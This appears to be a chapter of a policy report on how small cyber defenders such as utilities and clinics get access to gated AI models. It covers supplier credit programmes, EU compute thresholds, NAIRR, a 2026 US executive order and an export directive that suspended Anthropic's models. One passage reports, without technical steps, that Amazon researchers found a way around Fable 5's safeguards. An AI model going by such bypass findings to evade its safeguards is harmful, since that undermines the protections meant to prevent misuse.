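OpenAI presumably gets back some of the money it spends on the December credits. The recipient uses them to buy OpenAI's models through AWS, and AWS's product listing, *OpenAI Daybreak Blue*, names OpenAI as the seller. If AWS kept 30% for running the models (an invented figure), OpenAI would pay $50,000 and get $35,000 back. AWS would keep the other $15,000 as revenue and perhaps gain a customer.

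Bedrock also offers models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others, which makes it easier to change models without leaving AWS. But a recipient can't use the credits to test whether another company's model would do the job better or more cheaply.

AWS and OpenAI engineers will also work together inside some customers' systems. 최 (2026), in *AWS·오픈AI, 보안 AI 협력 강화⋯취약점 대응에 최대 2500만달러 지원*, reports that customers keep control of their data and can keep running what the engineers build, in their own AWS accounts, after the engineers leave. Because the finished work stays on AWS, it may make AWS hard to give up, much as Microsoft's consultants did with the G5.

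Amazon has a financial interest in both main model companies. It was a lead investor in the $122 billion that OpenAI raised by March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft*. It also owns part of Anthropic, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of this stake by about $50.5 billion in one quarter. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so it cannot use them to decide who gets Claude.

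The FTC's staff studied earlier versions of these ties, between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars, and the model companies had agreed to spend much of it on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". At least one agreement effectively barred a model company from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. One cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends. The staff warned that such deals could make it costly for model companies to change cloud providers, and that a cloud company might consider limiting the compute it sells to its partner's competitors. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

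The report came out in January 2025, days before a new administration took office. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) treated statements by members of the incoming majority as a guide to later enforcement. One of the restrictions ended by private agreement in April 2026, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's models appeared on AWS's Bedrock service a day after the news broke, which gave defenders who already use AWS a new option.

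### The case for letting suppliers choose

The suppliers acted quickly and on a large scale. In August 2025 IFP asked the US government to organise a national effort and secure $1 billion a year from AI companies. It noted that Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, had received only a few million dollars. Thirteen months later OpenAI alone promised $1 billion. Even if keeping that promise costs OpenAI only $200 million, that is far more than Alpha-Omega had received.

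Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%. At that rate, the company needs about $180 million in sales to earn the $20 million that its Glasswing credits might cost. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects as well as those of its shareholders. They can therefore justify a gift that never pays for itself, but this duty does not determine whether a bank or a utility should receive it.

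Suppliers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and they see attempts at misuse across many accounts. A public agency that wanted to vet users would have to get much of this information from them. OpenAI has less of this advantage on Bedrock if nobody can read the requests there, because it then depends more on its checks before approval.

A supplier also has good reason to vet applicants carefully, because if it approves an attacker, the public may blame it for the damage, and it may lose customers and face lawsuits or new restrictions. But if it refuses an honest utility that hackers later break into, hardly anyone will connect the two events. A supplier that thinks only of its own risk will therefore refuse too many small applicants, even if it has no wish to favor large ones.

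### What would show bias

The companies that choose recipients have a conflict of interest, because they can gain from choosing some and not others, but this doesn't prove that they have chosen badly. Google, for example, has invested billions in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Anthropic might have wanted to please an investor. But Google also maintains a browser and a phone operating system that billions of people use, so an impartial judge would probably have picked it too.

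To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need data on applicants as well as recipients. For each application, the supplier would have to record the applicant's size and sector, its ability to use the grant, whether it was already a customer, which cloud it used and whether it competed with the supplier. The supplier would also have to record its decision, the credits used, the weaknesses repaired and what the applicant spent with it a year later. An independent auditor could study the records and publish only totals.

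Suppose 200 applicants have equal need for a grant and equal ability to use it, and half of them are already the supplier's customers. The supplier accepts 60 of the 100 customers and 30 of the 100 others. It may be favoring its customers, or it may have found their identities easier to check.

The auditor could then compare the customers and non-customers who only just got in. If ten such customers repaired five weaknesses each and ten such non-customers repaired 15 each, the supplier was holding non-customers to a higher standard. It may have done so by mistake, but it could have got more repairs from the same credits by accepting fewer customers and more non-customers.

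For security vendors, the most useful records would be the dates when each one applied for and received access to a new model. If vendors that compete with the supplier's products regularly waited longer than equally qualified vendors that don't, safety checks would be a poor explanation for the delay.

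## How do compute rules and public computing programmes treat small organisations?

Governments could make defenders less dependent on suppliers by deciding who gets compute, or by providing it themselves. Most compute law is instead meant to help officials learn who is training powerful models and stop training that looks dangerous, and it hardly applies to small organisations. Several governments also give compute away, but mainly to researchers, and a water utility is poorly suited to a programme whose applicants are expected to submit a research proposal.

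### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments took an interest in compute. Compute is easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply to a buyer, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Large data centres are easy to detect, and their operators can measure how much computing each customer does.

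These properties allow three kinds of policy. Visibility means knowing who is building and using advanced AI, for example by having cloud companies report very large training runs. Enforcement means making people follow the rules, perhaps with chips that an authority can disable remotely. Allocation means steering compute towards some users and projects and away from others.

In one of the paper's examples of allocation, Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could generously subsidise the compute that cyber defenders need to run models, and could require anyone who builds a defensive tool with that compute to publish it as open source. Five of the paper's 19 authors, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI now runs the largest subsidy of this kind, directly rather than through a government.

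The paper also warns that extra compute is useful only to people with the skills to use it, and that many economists think it is better to give people money than goods. Both points apply to small defenders, who could use money, but not credits, to pay for an engineer. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving part of the world's existing computing capacity for poorer countries at a subsidised price, but concede that it would be hard to check whether the compute reached the people it was meant for. Later proposals for defenders resemble this suggestion.

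Their most ambitious proposal is a "compute reserve". One or more governments would buy most of the advanced chips at market price, then resell them or rent out time on them. The main aim would be to control the pace of AI development, but the reserve's managers would also choose who got compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that the reserve would push up chip prices, that its stock would lose value as newer chips appeared, and that its managers might have too much power.

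The main measures for visibility and enforcement are a European threshold for training compute and a proposed American identity check for cloud customers.

### Training thresholds

The European Union's AI Act uses the number of operations used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report major incidents. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers can contest the presumption.

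The threshold is in force. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in summer 2025 that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, and the July amendments to the Act did not change the threshold.

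None of this makes much difference to a small defender. Suppose a rural water association takes an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters and trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on a billion tokens of network records, so that the model learns what normal traffic between pump controllers looks like. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the number of operations is:

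*C* = 6*ND* = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹

The EU threshold is about 240,000 times higher. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 750 trillion operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, it would finish the job in about 39 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the association would pay less than $120.

Fine-tuning could have created a different legal problem, because someone who changes a model enough becomes responsible for it as its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* limits this to exceptional cases where the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A small organisation may not know how much compute the original training used. In that case, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The association's fine-tuning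 would need about 800 times as much compute to reach that threshold.

Under the Act, running the finished model doesn't count towards the threshold. If a utility's network produces ten million tokens of records a day, as in the earlier example, processing a year of them with the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than the fine-tuning did. Even if this did count, the utility would take nearly 200,000 years to reach 10²⁵.

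The exemption for small users strengthens the case for allocating compute to defenders, because it also covers attackers, who can fine-tune a model to write convincing phishing emails for the same $120. Sastry and colleagues recommended leaving small-scale compute out of regulation, because monitoring it would intrude on people's privacy and burden the economy. They accepted that some dangerous models would need little compute, and that better chips and algorithms would steadily increase what people could do below any fixed limit. As one remedy, they proposed directing more of the world's large-scale compute to defence.

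The threshold can still affect small defenders through their suppliers. If the Commission restricted a model that a hospital relied on, the hospital would lose access to it, however little compute the hospital used. Developers may also pass on the cost of complying, although Anthropic and OpenAI have so many customers that the cost per token would be tiny. An export order on a finished model could cut off foreign defenders more suddenly.

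### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, a check known as "know your customer" (KYC). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains that the companies would also have to report dealings with foreigners that could lead to the training of certain large AI models. The department was worried about models that could help with cyberattacks.

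The proposal also covers foreign companies that resell American cloud services. Arnold & Porter's *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS* (2024) traces the proposal to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and notes that Commerce could exempt some providers from the checks and restrict access for customers from certain countries. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the proposal.

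This rule would require nothing of an American utility. A clinic in Kenya that rents cloud storage from a local reseller would have to show who it is, which might take an hour. The clinic may have done this already. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* reports that the Commerce Department believes many cloud companies and resellers already collect the information.

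The rule would be harder on volunteers who maintain software under a pseudonym from outside the United States, and on honest defenders in a country that Commerce restricted. The clinic has no plans to train a large model, so the reporting duty would not affect it.

Small defenders, American or not, already face stricter checks when they apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for gated models. A government that wants to help them would achieve more by helping them pass those private checks, for example by vouching for every licensed utility, than by simplifying a public rule that does not yet apply.

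### Relief for small firms

The AI Act is also more lenient with small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this leniency to somewhat larger companies called small mid-caps. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* defines small mid-caps as having fewer than 750 employees and, under one of two financial tests, no more than €150 million in annual turnover.

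Companies of either kind may describe a high-risk AI system on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. Their own quality checks must be in proportion to their size. They would also get priority in any EU-level "sandbox", a supervised setting where companies can test AI products before selling them. Each member state must have its own sandbox running by August 2027.

Organisations still have time to prepare. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, in August 2028.

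Almost all of this relief goes to companies that build AI systems. For example, a model that adjusts the chlorine in drinking water would probably count as high-risk, since a failure could poison people. If a 20-person start-up sells the model, the simplified form would save it some work. A utility that buys the model doesn't have to write the documentation, so the form doesn't help it. If the utility uses AI only to watch for intruders, the high-risk rules should not apply, because the Act's preamble excludes tools used purely for cybersecurity.

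Many small utilities would not qualify as SMEs. The EU's 2003 definition generally excludes enterprises in which public bodies hold a quarter or more of the shares or votes. A town-owned waterworks with two employees is therefore usually not a small enterprise in law, even though it has the same problems as a small enterprise.

Volunteer maintainers get a more useful exemption. The European Union requires a company that sells a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers about the information and technical help they will provide. It exempts people who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, so a volunteer whose free library is built into a manufacturer's pump controller doesn't have to sign an agreement. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models.

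One duty does apply to nearly every organisation that uses AI at work. The original Act required these organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union found that this burdened smaller enterprises most, and now requires only that organisations take measures to support their staff's understanding. It also asks the Commission and member states to help, for instance by offering training. A free course on how to check an AI model's warnings might help a small utility more than all the other relief combined.

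All these provisions save small organisations some trouble, but none of them gives a defender a single token, or a reason to expect one.

### The National AI Research Resource

The United States has provided compute to people outside the large companies mainly through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. Sastry and colleagues treat it as a model case of allocation. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts its capacity at around 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), roughly that of 5,000 H100 chips.

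NAIRR's capacity would be large for a university but is very small for a country. Running continuously at full speed, all of NAIRR would need about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training compute above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Renting 5,000 chips for a year at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $131 million, compared with the $1 billion in subsidised access that OpenAI wants defenders to use in six months. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts its pledge at list price. Nagar and Eaves conclude that NAIRR is probably too small even for American researchers alone.

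NAIRR is open to researchers, educators, students, non-profits and some small businesses. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that by September 2026 it had connected about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states with AI resources. The NSF counts over 800 research projects but does not say how many belonged to small organisations. Security research qualifies. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* lists cybersecurity among the fields in which the NAIRR pilot has produced breakthroughs.

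Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes a monthly application cycle that is separate from the NSF's grant competitions. This is fast by the standards of research funding, but too slow for a utility that has just found an intruder in its network.

#### How much of NAIRR depends on companies

NAIRR gets its compute from government bodies, which contribute time on supercomputers such as those at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory, and from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, which donate cloud credits and other resources. GovExec (2026) also lists OpenAI among the partners. The NSF says there are more than 25 private-sector partners, including non-profits, but doesn't give their share of the computing in its announcement. The NSF also says NAIRR will keep working closely with them.

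The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September the NSF made NAIRR permanent by awarding $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with a partner in Texas. The operations centre will build a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing.

The award covers operations, management and coordination but not infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if it could be spent on chips, 5,000 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $150 million, more than four times the whole award. NAIRR therefore has a permanent office, but its capacity still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

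NAIRR shows that a public programme can act as an intermediary between companies that donate credits and the people who receive them. The San Diego centre doesn't sell AI models, so it has no commercial reason to prefer a future customer. But Microsoft credits still work only on Microsoft's cloud, and a donor that dislikes how the programme uses its gift can give less next year. The programme could manage without Microsoft if the company provided a tenth of NAIRR's computing, but if it provided half, staff would probably be reluctant to upset it.

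### Other public programmes

Most other public programmes follow the same pattern, in which researchers propose a project and get a fixed amount of computing time.

| Programme | Computing power | Who can apply | How it allocates compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips | Researchers, educators, students, non-profits, some small businesses | By project, in a monthly cycle |
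| ACCESS (US) | A range of advanced computing systems | Researchers | By project |
| INCITE (US) | Energy Department supercomputers, including Frontier | Researchers with very large calculations | By project, once a year |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Over 5,000 Nvidia chips in its largest machine | Researchers and some companies | By project |
| EuroHPC and AI Factories (EU) | A network of supercomputers, with nine more planned in 2025 | Researchers, public bodies and companies | By project; free for researchers |
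| CalCompute (California) | Still in planning | Intended for researchers and start-ups | Not yet settled |

ACCESS, which the NSF also runs, is the easiest American programme for a beginner, because its smallest awards require little more than a short project description. At the other extreme, INCITE applicants compete on scientific merit and have to show that their calculation needs one of the world's largest computers. Hardly any defensive work needs a computer that large. The association's fine-tuning job, for example, would occupy one chip for less than two days.

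Europe's EuroHPC Joint Undertaking shares supercomputers among countries, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Nagar and Eaves report that companies can use them if they promise to publish their results. That is a reasonable condition for free computing in most fields, but a company that searched its own software for flaws could not safely publish what it found until its customers had installed the fixes. It would need permission to delay publication, or to publish the method without the flaws.

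The EU's AI Factories, which build on EuroHPC, have a broader purpose. They combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and industry in fields such as health and manufacturing. A start-up that makes security tools for hospitals could plausibly fit that purpose, but a hospital that wants someone to monitor its network at night needs a different kind of help.

The UK's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about as many chips as NAIRR's total in chip equivalents, for a population about a fifth the size of the US's. California offers less so far. Nagar and Eaves found that the bill behind CalCompute only set up a commission to study the idea, without specifying any machines. New York's Empire AI provides computing, but to the state's leading universities.

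Public descriptions of these programmes rarely show what share of the compute goes to small organisations. Even an accurate figure could mislead, because a rural water utility and a start-up with ten employees who all hold doctorates in machine learning would both count as small, though they have little in common. The number of recipients with no technical staff would be more useful, and it is probably close to zero for programmes that select on the quality of a research proposal.

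### Can a research grant protect a network?

Capacity would not be the main obstacle to using public machines for defence, at least with small models. In the earlier example, reading a year of one utility's records took 5.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could do in about eight days even at a tenth of its rated speed. Doing the same for the 45,000 smallest American water systems would take the equivalent of 970 H100s running all year, or about a fifth of NAIRR's capacity. These estimates assume a hypothetical volume of records. A model this small might also miss a clever intruder, and one ten times larger would need about twice NAIRR's entire capacity.

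Processing the applications would be harder. NAIRR connected about 900 teams in its first two and a half years, or about 360 a year. At that pace, it would take 125 years to serve 45,000 water systems one at a time. The programme would have to let an organisation that represents thousands of water systems, such as a rural water association, submit a single application for all of them and run the service.

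Shared supercomputers also operate in a way that suits research, usually queuing jobs until there is room to run them. A physicist can wait two days for the results of a simulation, but if a utility's records wait six hours, an intruder has that long to reach the pumps before a model analyses the records. Managers could reserve some chips so that they are always available, but those chips would sit idle during quiet periods, and the managers would have to arrange a substitute whenever the machine closed for maintenance.

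Research awards are also temporary. A professor can write a paper and apply for another award, but a utility that relied on one for monitoring would have the same problem as a recipient of four-month credits, because it would still need compute after the award ended.

China treats compute more like a utility. Nagar and Eaves describe a national network that links computing centres so that researchers can pay for what they use. This suits continuous work better than a grant, because users don't have to prove every year that their project is new. But it doesn't help those who cannot pay, and China built the network for universities and companies rather than small defenders. American export controls may also leave the network short of chips.

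Even with better scheduling, a public supercomputer cannot run a gated model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber unless the company agrees to install it there, because both companies keep their models' parameters secret. A company would have good reasons to refuse, since anyone who stole the parameters could use the model without safeguards. Universities may be poor places to keep the parameters secret, because they give thousands of visiting researchers access to their machines.

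A public programme could instead hand out donated credits for these models, which would run on the supplier's own computers. The recipient would then need the programme's approval for the credits and the supplier's approval for the model, so the supplier could still refuse. For work that doesn't need a gated model, public machines can run open-weight models without a supplier's approval. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that these are about eight months behind the best models. That lag matters more for finding new flaws than for noticing that someone has logged in from an unusual country.

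Public computing programmes provide machines but not the staff that small organisations lack. An exception is the AI sandbox run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. IT Brew's *MITRE pushes cyber-minded agencies to play in AI sandbox* reported that in October 2024 MITRE added a supercomputer for federal agencies to share. Agencies could bring their own data, and MITRE's engineers would help to prepare it. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, wanted to train models to do the work of security analysts, so that one human analyst could manage ten such models.

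Clancy hoped that such agents might eventually give small companies their first cyber analysts. He also said that the open-source models of 2024 could not interpret raw network data, and that MITRE would have to build models that could. Models have improved greatly since then. But the sandbox served federal agencies, which seldom have the fewest security staff, and a small company would benefit only if someone turned the research into a product it could use.

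Public research computing can contribute most at that earlier stage. A university team could spend a few months on NAIRR training a small model to recognise attacks on pump controllers, test it on records from several utilities, and publish the parameters. Such a project has a clear end, needs no gated model and produces something every utility can use. Publishing the parameters would also fit Sastry and colleagues' suggestion that defensive tools built with subsidised compute should be open to all. But NAIRR doesn't provide the computer each utility would need to run the model, or a person to respond to its warnings.

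## How can governments widen or cut off access?

A government needs the supplier's agreement to run a gated model on a public supercomputer, but it can influence access without owning any computers. It can ask a supplier to admit certain defenders or forbid the supplier to serve others. The United States did both in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order meant partly to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced AI tools. Ten days later his Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

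### The executive order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) creates a category called "covered frontier models". A model is covered when the director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials that the model's cyber abilities pass a threshold. Officials may share test results with developers and researchers, but the tests themselves are classified, so a hospital cannot work out for itself whether a model it wants to use is covered.

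The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will count as covered. If the model will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials select together. Even a defender chosen as a trusted partner therefore has to wait while officials examine the model.

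If attackers get a comparable model eight months after a new one is ready, a full 30-day review would use up about an eighth of the defenders' head start. Eight months is the lag that Ee and Kraprayoon estimate for open-weight models. The delay may be worthwhile if officials find a serious fault in the model's safeguards or use the time to repair government systems.

The order states the purpose of choosing trusted partners, which is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it doesn't list criteria or specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree. It also states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

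Another part of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and operators of essential services to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same code twice, confirm the flaws they find, and decide which patches should come first.

### What the government has done since

The White House announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already operating inside the Treasury and that open-source software providers were taking part. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. The administration had not said how it would protect the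 data, which is a serious gap because a list of unpatched flaws in American banks and power companies would be very useful to an attacker.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises for the Gold Eagle clearinghouse were overblown, but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first. It could also save maintainers time by merging duplicate reports. If three companies report the same flaw in a library, a volunteer who spends half an hour on each report would save an hour.

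Banks may benefit first, as the law firm K&L Gates infers from the Treasury's statements that the early focus will be on financial institutions (*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). But a bank that submits its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits, according to a lawyer cited in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026). K&L Gates noted in July that the main legal protections for sharing such information were authorised only until 30 September. A community bank without its own lawyers would therefore have reason to hesitate before submitting flaws.

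Officials went through the finished framework for developers with selected companies on 4 August, and the White House does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The known details come from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models.

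*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers.

### Whether small organisations have a route in

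On paper, the order widens access by telling the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue directives and guidance that make it easier for state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

The order's promise is weak. CISA's binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies, so a utility would get only guidance. The order depends on Congress for money and explicitly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a rural hospital that asked for a covered model and heard nothing could not sue. The order also directs budget officials to look for grant money, but for applicants developing AI tools to find flaws, so a start-up might qualify but a waterworks would not.

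CISA itself was slow to get access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA did not have Mythos Preview, although some other federal agencies did. It received the model around 10 June, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*, which relays a report by Defense One. CISA was supposed to help small operators get such models, and its guidance was due in early July, only a few weeks after that.

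A small utility is even less likely to get access by becoming a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America, and reports widespread confusion about it. A utility with two employees can't prepare an application if it can't read the programme's conditions. It is more likely to benefit if its security vendor or an association such as MS-ISAC becomes a partner, or if a scheme like the Texas water pilot reaches its state.

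### The suspension of Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes the letter as an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

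Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. An American hospital therefore lost access to Fable 5 because of a rule about foreign nationals. Better records of nationality would have solved only part of the problem, because a hospital with one Canadian engineer would still have had to keep that engineer from using the model while the rest of the staff used it.

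| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
| September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing Mythos 5 |

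The letter cited "national security authorities" without describing the danger. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could do the same tasks, and argued that the researchers' finding did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government has not published its own account, so outsiders have only Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

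A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that the order extended technology-transfer laws to people who merely use the technology.

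The executive order's assurance about licences gave no protection here because it states only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department used separate powers it already had under export law.

#### Who kept access and who lost it

The directive named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic left its other models running, so some organisations could keep using the older Mythos Preview. Dragos, which protects industrial systems, and Cisco, which makes network equipment, both confirmed that they still had access, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). They kept it because the order did not cover that model, not because anyone had judged them more trustworthy than the partners who lost Mythos 5.

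Constantin also reports that ENISA was cut off, though it probably lost promised access rather than a tool it was already using. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as about to join Glasswing. In September, Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA had only recently begun testing. The export order was one cause of the delay, but ENISA and Anthropic had also spent months negotiating the terms.

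#### How access came back

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. All were American organisations. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with officials when its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could regain access.

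Access to Fable 5 came back, but the model remains more restricted than before. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report, and it warned that the filter would also block a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The news site CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. The filter mostly affects defenders without approval for a gated model, such as a volunteer who uses the public version to check code.

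The government still influences who gets new models, although the export controls have not been in force since 30 June and Anthropic now takes applications for a later model, Mythos 5.2, through its verification programme. On 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) cites two people who said that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied giving approvals for private companies' releases. OpenAI may well have been free to refuse the request, but Anthropic had just switched off two models, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

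### Would a second supplier have helped?

As far as anyone knows, the Glasswing partners who lost Mythos 5 had done nothing to cause it, and Anthropic publicly opposed the order. A defender can therefore follow every rule, stay on good terms with its supplier and still lose its model overnight. The damage in June was probably modest, since Mythos 5 was three days old and few partners could have come to depend on it. A two-week loss would be worse for a hospital that used such a model to watch its network every night. A recipient of credits that expire after 17 weeks would also lose about an eighth of the time it had to use them, unless the supplier extended the deadline.

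An organisation that can switch between suppliers is safer, but only up to a point. Let *s* be the chance that any one supplier cuts the defender off during a year, and *g* the chance that the government cuts off every supplier in the country. If the suppliers' decisions are independent and the defender has accounts with *n* of them, the chance of losing them all in the same year is:

*L* = 1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *sⁿ*)

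With invented values of 10% for *s* and 5% for *g*, the risk is 14.5% with one supplier and about 6% with two. With ten it is still 5%, because adding American suppliers does not reduce the risk that comes from the US government.

In June, a second supplier would have helped defenders, because the order applied only to Anthropic, and OpenAI's existing models stayed available. But the GPT-5.6 episode is a reason not to rely on a second supplier, because within two weeks the government had affected the newest models of both companies that run the largest programmes for defenders.

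The same limit applies to schemes in which suppliers don't choose the recipients. A charity with $10 million in Mythos 5 credits would have had no usable credits to award on 13 June, however fair its rules for awarding them.

### A federal route for priority defenders

IAPS and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, want the federal government to create a way for priority defenders to get access to advanced models. The June episode partly supports this proposal. Once the Commerce Department agreed on a group of American defenders, Anthropic could begin restoring their access almost immediately. If officials had approved that group beforehand, its members might never have lost access.

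An agreement of this kind would help only if it also restrained the government. The executive order creates no enforceable rights, so it would not have helped a utility on 12 June. A stronger agreement could let approved defenders keep working during a review unless officials had evidence against them, and require officials to give notice and reasons before cutting off access. It could also guarantee an older model as a substitute, which is what allowed Dragos and Cisco to keep working.

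The agreement would also have to reserve places for small organisations or the bodies that serve them, because a department with two weeks to draw up a list will start with companies it already knows. Public descriptions of the June group do not show whether it included any rural hospital or small utility.

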